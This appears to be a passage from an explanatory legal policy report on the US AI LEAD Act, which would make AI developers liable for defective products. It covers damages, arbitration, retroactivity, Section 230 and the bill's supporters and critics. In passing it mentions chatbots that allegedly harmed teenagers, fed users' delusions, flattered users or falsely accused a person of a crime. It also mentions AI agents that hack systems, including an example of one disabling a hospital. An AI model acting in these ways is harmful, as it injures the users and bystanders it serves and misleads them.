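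Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no fixed, minimum or maximum amount for them. It does not mention punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate anyone. Because the bill refers to "damages, restitution, or other compensation", a developer can argue that "damages" means only compensatory damages. Plaintiffs can reply that the word is not limited to compensation.

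Section 201 addresses contracts like the one Jane Doe described to the Senate, with its forced arbitration and $100 cap. It would bar developers from using terms that waive any right, proscribe "any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit liability for harm, and would make such terms unenforceable. This applies to contracts with business customers and the public. A $100 cap on compensation for a child's injuries would surely fail. A ban on class actions seems to fail too, as does an arbitration clause, which keeps the customer out of court.

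But the bill never uses the word "arbitration", and that could lead to years of litigation. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and the Supreme Court makes exceptions only when Congress clearly intended them. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Court sent customers to arbitration even though a consumer law gave them a "right to sue" and voided any waiver of their rights. Section 201 is stronger than that law because it mentions forums. Still, when Congress freed victims of sexual harassment from forced arbitration in 2022, it mentioned arbitration by name. Adding a sentence to this bill that does so would avoid the litigation.

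### Time limits and foreign developers

A claimant would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. That period would not run while the claimant is under 18 or lacks the capacity to make legal decisions because of a mental illness or intellectual disability. The 15-year-old with the companion chatbot could therefore wait until the day before his 22nd birthday, but his parents would not get that extra time if they were suing over their own losses. The period would also pause from the filing of a complaint against "a developer or deployer" until final judgment, which seems to let a patient who sued a developer first sue the deployer years later.

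Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to accept legal papers before making a system available there. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents and could ask a court to stop an unregistered developer from deploying its products. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much larger draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, contains matching provisions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, singled out these provisions for praise in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It pointed out that anyone suing a Chinese developer now has to serve papers under the Hague Convention, which is especially slow in China.

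An agent can receive legal papers for a developer, but appointing one does not put any of the developer's money within an American court's reach, and the bill does not state that it amounts to accepting the court's jurisdiction. An injunction would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In those cases the stand-in rule would shift liability to American deployers.

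### Is a federal claim out of place?

The foundation liked the rest of the liability scheme less. It argued that product liability traditionally belongs to the states, and that when such a case reaches federal court because the parties come from different states, the judge still applies state law. It cited *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1938 that there is no federal general common law. A freestanding federal claim for defective AI would depart from that tradition, and the objection applies equally to the AI LEAD Act.

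This history is right, but *Erie* only restrains federal judges from inventing general law, and Congress can still enact it. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, a power the bill's findings invoke twice. A chatbot that a Californian company sells over the internet to customers in every state is a clear case of interstate commerce. Federal injury claims also have a precedent. Since 1908 injured railway workers have sued their employers for negligence under a federal statute, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1912. The remaining question is whether it is wise for federal judges to build up a second body of product law alongside the one that state judges already have.

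The bill would leave most state law standing. It would preempt, or displace, state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". Leake & Andersson describe the result as a safety net of minimal protection beneath a patchwork of state laws, to which 38 states added about 100 measures in 2025.

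This is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' findings, in which they promise developers certainty and "more predictable legal outcomes". A developer would know that its software is a product in every federal court and that a claimant in a state without strict liability could use the federal version. But it would not know the most it could owe anywhere, because state claims would survive with their own tests for a defect, and a claimant could plead both state and federal claims and keep whichever worked better. A rival draft under negotiation in September 2026 combined a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). An override gives companies much more predictability but may give injured people less protection. The AI LEAD Act would set a predictable minimum level of liability, which helps claimants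 more than developers.

### Harm before enactment

Section 501 would apply the act to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm and the conduct behind it came earlier. Barnes & Thornburg calls this the most notable of the bill's potential shortcomings and sees due process and fairness concerns in it. For example, a company that released a chatbot in 2024 could be sued under rules that did not exist at the time.

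The Supreme Court set out the test for retroactive laws in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A court first asks whether Congress expressly stated how far back the statute reaches. If so, the court follows that instruction unless the Constitution forbids it. Otherwise, the court presumes that the statute does not attach new liability to old conduct. Section 501 is explicit, so developers could not rely on the presumption and would need a constitutional argument.

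That argument usually loses. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976) the Court let Congress charge coal companies for lung disease in miners who had already left the industry, because spreading the cost was a rational aim. It set a limit in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), when it freed a former coal company from paying for retired miners' health care, though the majority could not agree on a reason. Developers have a weaker argument than that company against negligence claims, because state law already required them to take reasonable care. Their argument is stronger where the bill creates new liability, such as strict liability in a state that had none, or damages for distorted behaviour. In *Landgraf* the Court also warned that retroactive punitive damages would raise a serious constitutional question, another reason the bill should have addressed them.

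Adam Raine died in 2025, so if the bill became law soon, his parents would have until at least 2029 to file a federal claim, unless a judgment or settlement in their state case barred it.

### Would product status defeat Section 230?

The bill never mentions Section 230, and courts are slow to find that one federal statute has implicitly limited another. Its text therefore does not go as far as Barnes & Thornburg's claim that the bill forecloses Section 230 immunity by treating AI systems as products. By contrast, a separate title of Blackburn's draft would explicitly repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, as Barnes & Thornburg noted in a later commentary.

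Section 230 protection depends on whether a claim treats the defendant as the publisher of information that someone else provided, not on whether the defendant sells a product. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the housing site Roommates.com for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools that the site had designed to filter listings by sex and sexual orientation. A chatbot that invents a crime looks like the search tools, while one that faithfully summarises a web page looks more like the text box. The Congressional Research Service therefore expected protection to vary between products, and even between claims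 about the same product.

Courts have mostly avoided the question. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that judges in the first wave of chatbot cases relied on ordinary negligence, defamation and product law without discussing Section 230. In October 2025 an expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI's failure to plead a Section 230 defence suggested that companies doubted it would work. OpenAI pleaded it in *Raine* the next month. SiliconANGLE (2026) later reported on an event where Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, argued that it should not cover content that AI companies generate. Another speaker, Miers, replied that AI also ranks, sorts and edits other people's material, which the law has long protected.

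Wyden's view will probably prevail for most of what a chatbot writes, but because the company's own model generated the text, not because a statute defines the model as a product. Miers's point is stronger than it first seems, because the bill's broad definition of an AI system covers the feeds on TikTok and Instagram. Quinn Emanuel reports that courts already disagree about those feeds: a federal appeals court let a claim over TikTok's algorithm proceed in 2024, and a New York appeals court held in 2025 that Section 230 protects such algorithms. A family that sued under the AI LEAD Act over videos their child was shown would face the same dispute.

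### What the finding on "expressive speech" can do

The bill's sixth finding cannot bind a court, so the bill would not settle whether a chatbot's output is speech, a question *Garcia* left open. In the Florida State University shooting case, a widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

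The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* argues that plaintiffs who classify AI outputs as products bypass the First Amendment and Section 230. This is persuasive when the claim concerns a missing age check or crisis alert. It is much less persuasive when the AI's words themselves cause the harm, and the bill invites such claims by including reputational injury in its definition of harm.

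Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his case proceed under ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Georgia judge had ruled for OpenAI in a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025, partly because the company had worked hard to reduce false statements. Under the bill's strict liability ground, that effort would not be a defence. But the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, and in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) it stopped a public figure from avoiding the defamation rules by suing for emotional distress instead. If chatbot output is speech, a court is unlikely to let a plaintiff avoid those rules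 by suing over a defective product.

The finding could still influence how judges read the act, and developers' lawyers may well be the first to quote it. Judges prefer an interpretation that avoids a constitutional conflict, so a statement that Congress did not mean to regulate expression gives them a reason to limit "defect" to features such as age checks, alerts and memory.

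## Who supports and opposes the bill, and what has Congress done with it?

Twelve organisations endorsed the AI LEAD Act when Durbin and Hawley introduced it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement. Three bring lawsuits or represent people who do: the American Association for Justice, the national lobby of plaintiffs' trial lawyers; the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm; and the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit that litigates against technology companies. The law firm and the nonprofit represented Megan Garcia against Character Technologies. Four are child-safety or parents' groups: Fairplay for Kids, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, ParentsSOS and Parents RISE!. Encode AI, Issue One and the Transparency Coalition work on technology policy, and the Human Line Project supports people who say chatbots fed their delusions. Bria AI, which sells image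 generators, is the only AI company.

Most of these supporters argued that AI should be treated like any other product. Linda Lipsen, who runs the trial lawyers' association, wanted victims to be able to take their cases to a judge and jury, as they can with other products. The Transparency Coalition pointed to more than 120 years of product and consumer law covering everything from car brakes to aspirin. Encode AI and Issue One also argued that Congress protected social media companies from liability too early, through Section 230, and that the same companies now build AI. They may be right, but the bill doesn't change Section 230, so it would prevent a repeat only if courts decide that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots.

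Bria endorsed the bill for development standards that aren't in it. Its chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, wrote that the bill's greatest value lies in moving beyond punishment after the fact by creating clear standards for responsible development. But developers would learn what the law required of them mostly from verdicts, which come after the fact.

Trial lawyers would gain from more litigation. They usually take a share of what an injured client wins, and the bill would give them a new federal claim, more kinds of harm to sue over and a chance to recover their fees. This is a reason to read their endorsement with some care, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. Lawyers who are paid only when they win also have little reason to take hopeless cases.

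The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, praised the bill but is not on the list. Its *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* discusses harms beyond those to children, including wrong medical and financial advice, damage from automated decisions, and business disruption. The group had earlier published its own liability proposal, which, like the bill, treats AI as a product and focuses on developers. But the group does not claim in its statement to have helped draft the bill. Its position concerns high-risk systems, whereas the bill covers nearly all software. Much of the bill's wording comes from the Restatements and ALEC's model act, so any influence the group had was probably on the idea rather than the text.

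### The critics

Opponents have written much less about this bill than about its relatives, so it matters which bill each of them had in mind.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in October 2025, argued that the AI LEAD Act would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools that they could have spent on keeping the United States ahead. Most of the article is about a second bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a day earlier. It would require developers of advanced AI to get the Energy Department's approval before releasing a system, and would fine those who didn't $1 million a day. The article's harshest quotation, from the policy analyst Dean Ball, is about that bill and not about liability.

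*Reason* also expected that *Garcia* and *Raine* might soon clarify whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care. In 2025 that was a fair argument for waiting, but it looks weaker now that *Garcia* has settled and there is no verdict in *Raine*.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the same liability provisions as they appear in Senator Blackburn's draft. It made three arguments that carry over:

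- Training a model is not like designing a car, because the model will behave in ways that its developer can't predict.
- Existing law probably already reaches a company that knowingly releases a flawed tool, and state attorneys general can already act against unfair and deceptive practices.
- Private lawyers will sue small developers, who may have to pay for a defence they can't afford even if they win.

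The argument about small developers seems to me the best of these, because the bill has no exemption for small firms.

The bill offers nothing towards the legal costs of a developer that wins its case. The argument that developers can't predict what their models will do is weaker, because a developer still decides whether to release its model, and somebody has to bear the loss if it guesses wrong.

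Cato also defended releasing models early and fixing them later. It gave the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. Users reported the problem and OpenAI responded. A quick fix would count in OpenAI's favour under negligence law, but it would not be a defence to strict liability. Some users also encounter the fault before anyone reports it.

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, opposed an Illinois bill, HB5044, that would make chatbot providers liable for injuries no matter how careful they were. It argued that a brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory and fails in predictable ways, while a chatbot changes with every update and the same answer can help one user and harm another. It also objected that the bill's definition of a chatbot could cover search engines and GPS directions, an objection that applies more strongly to the AI LEAD Act's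 definition of an AI system.

NetChoice accepted negligence and fraud law and asked only that liability depend on actual wrongdoing, so it should have little objection to the federal bill's two negligence grounds. It would object to strict liability, but even there the federal bill makes a claimant prove a defect, which NetChoice says the Illinois bill does not clearly do. NetChoice also wrongly called liability without fault foreign to traditional law. American courts have imposed it on manufacturers for decades. NetChoice would have had a better argument from a comment to section 402A, which exempts properly made and labelled prescription drugs from strict liability because some of their risks are unavoidable. A developer could ask for similar treatment.

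### Does liability slow innovation?

The sponsors and endorsers reply that liability rewards companies for building safer products. Neither they nor the three critics offer any measurements, so both sides rely on analogies and arguments about incentives.

There is some evidence from other industries about the effects of product liability. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. It started again after a 1994 law barred most suits over small planes more than 18 years old. But the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that low or moderate liability costs led American manufacturers to do more product research, and that only very high costs reduced innovation.

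If AI is similar, the answer depends on how much developers have to pay. The AI LEAD Act does not cap damages, and a design defect is present in every copy of a model, so one successful legal theory could support thousands of claims. A large company can insure against those losses or absorb them, but a start-up may not be able to, so the bill could protect the largest developers from competition.

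The argument about China is less convincing. A Chinese developer that serves American customers would legally face the same liability, though collecting damages from it would be difficult. American companies that sell in Europe will also face liability without fault there under the EU directive.

### What the AI companies have said

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list of endorsers. OpenAI's closest public statement to a position on the bill came in September 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend Hawley's hearing on AI agents. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted to work with Hawley and others on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not commit it to any position on liability.

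On 29 September 2026, the leaders of the four companies signed a milder accord with President Donald Trump, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It provides for internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called it "morally binding", but an injured person can't sue over a moral obligation, so the accord doesn't make developers liable for defective products, as the AI LEAD Act is meant to do.

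### The bill in committee

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. Durbin is the committee's senior Democrat but not its chair, so he can't schedule a vote. In June 2026, a tracker's copy of the Senate record still listed the referral as the last action, and at the end of August another copy showed no roll-call votes. Neither copy lists a House version.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, became cosponsors on 18 March 2026. It is unclear whether Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, is still a cosponsor. A May copy of the U.S. Senate record lists her as joining on 19 March, but the August copy omits her. She may have withdrawn, or one of the copies may be wrong.

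Durbin has had more success with narrower rights to sue. The DEFIANCE Act, which lets victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries sue the people who make or spread them, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Senators may find it harder to agree on the AI LEAD Act, because its defendants include some of the country's most valuable companies, while those under the DEFIANCE Act are mostly individuals.

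### Blackburn's draft and the White House framework

On 18 March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a 291-page discussion draft with 17 titles. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by her office, lists among the draft's provisions the AI LEAD Act's four grounds for suing developers and its rule on deployers who modify or misuse a system. The draft's many other provisions include online safety rules for children, new copyright limits on AI training, and audits for political bias. It also creates a separate duty of care for chatbot developers, with the Federal Trade Commission setting minimum safeguards.

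Blackburn presented this as the federal rulebook that Trump had asked for. Two days later the White House published its own, much lighter framework. The law firm Alston & Bird counted developer liability among the notable differences between the two. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes the White House framework as a non-binding set of recommendations that relies on existing agencies and industry standards and would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but the White House did not want them to penalise developers when other people use a model unlawfully. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act's strict liability ground covers misuse that a developer could have foreseen.

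The draft was so large that almost everyone could find something in it to dislike. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, called it a "mood board" of grievances against Big Tech in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point* (2026). Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by 26 March, according to Latham & Watkins. A month later she was still making the case for it in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by her office, where she argued that coffee pot makers and theme park owners owe their customers a duty of care and that only Big Tech escapes one. Including the AI LEAD Act in the draft gave it a second route through Congress, but also tied it to disputes over copyright and Section 230 that it had avoided as a separate bill.

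### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed reducing developers' liability. Her RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect them from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model's design, abilities and limits, and keep them up to date. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection.

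Suppose a diagnostic model misses a tumour and the doctor relies on its result. Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could sue the developer, and the hospital would normally owe nothing under the federal statute. Under the RISE Act, a developer that had published the required documents would be immune, and the patient would have to show that the doctor was at fault. Lummis's approach makes sense if doctors can judge when to trust a model, but less so if the model is right so often that checking it seems pointless. It also would not address cases like *Garcia* or *Raine*, in which teenagers used a chatbot directly, with no professional involved.

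### The duty-of-care talks

By September 2026, after the disclosures about hacking by AI agents, senators were mainly discussing catastrophic risks. Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that negotiators were debating a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

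This duty of care resembles the one in negligence law, but a cabinet secretary would examine whether the developer had been careful. The AI LEAD Act leaves that to an injured person and a court. An official can act before anyone is hurt, but may prefer not to act at all, and a fine or a blocked release does not pay for a victim's care.

The talks quickly ran into disputes over how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, though the bill remained the most likely route to action that year. The main Republican negotiator was Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress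 far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

### Two blocked bills

Senators also tried to pass two AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The first was the AI Emergency Button Act (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*), from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it on 16 September (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). The second was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, from Mark Warner,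 a Virginia Democrat. Cruz objected to it on 29 September (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The AI LEAD Act would be just as easy to block, so it would need time in committee and on the Senate floor, which Republican leaders control. Some of them wanted an AI law but were working on a different one. John Thune, the majority leader, thought the bill he and Cruz were negotiating with Klobuchar was the "right approach", according to Roll Call, though he doubted it would gain traction. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said AI companies could regulate themselves. Hawley's calls for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party.

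### Two newer liability proposals

Around 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It covers a much smaller range of harm than the AI LEAD Act, but it applies to more people and adds criminal penalties. As Hawley outlined it, developers would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. In the earlier example of an agent that disables a hospital, the delivery company would usually owe nothing under the AI LEAD Act, but under Hawley's plan it could be liable simply for deploying the agent recklessly.

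The criminal part may be harder to enforce. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which legislators wrote with human culprits in mind. Ohm thought state injury law could already apply to AI companies, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. That recommendation is closer to the AI LEAD Act than to Hawley's newer bill.

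Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, said it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* said it would help people harmed by emerging AI systems win damages. The emphasis on third parties suggests a concern with bystanders, such as the stroke patient in the hospital example. The AI LEAD Act covers both bystanders and users. Unlike Trahan's draft, it has a Republican cosponsor and is before a Senate committee.

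### The end of the Congress

Warner expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after the midterm elections on 3 November, which would leave only the lame-duck session to pass the bill. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. To revive the AI LEAD Act after that, a senator would have to reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee.

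Durbin will not be in the Senate to reintroduce the bill, because he announced in April 2025 that he would not run for re-election. Lummis is also leaving. Hawley's term runs until January 2031, so he could reintroduce it with a new Democratic partner, and Welch and King are already cosponsors.
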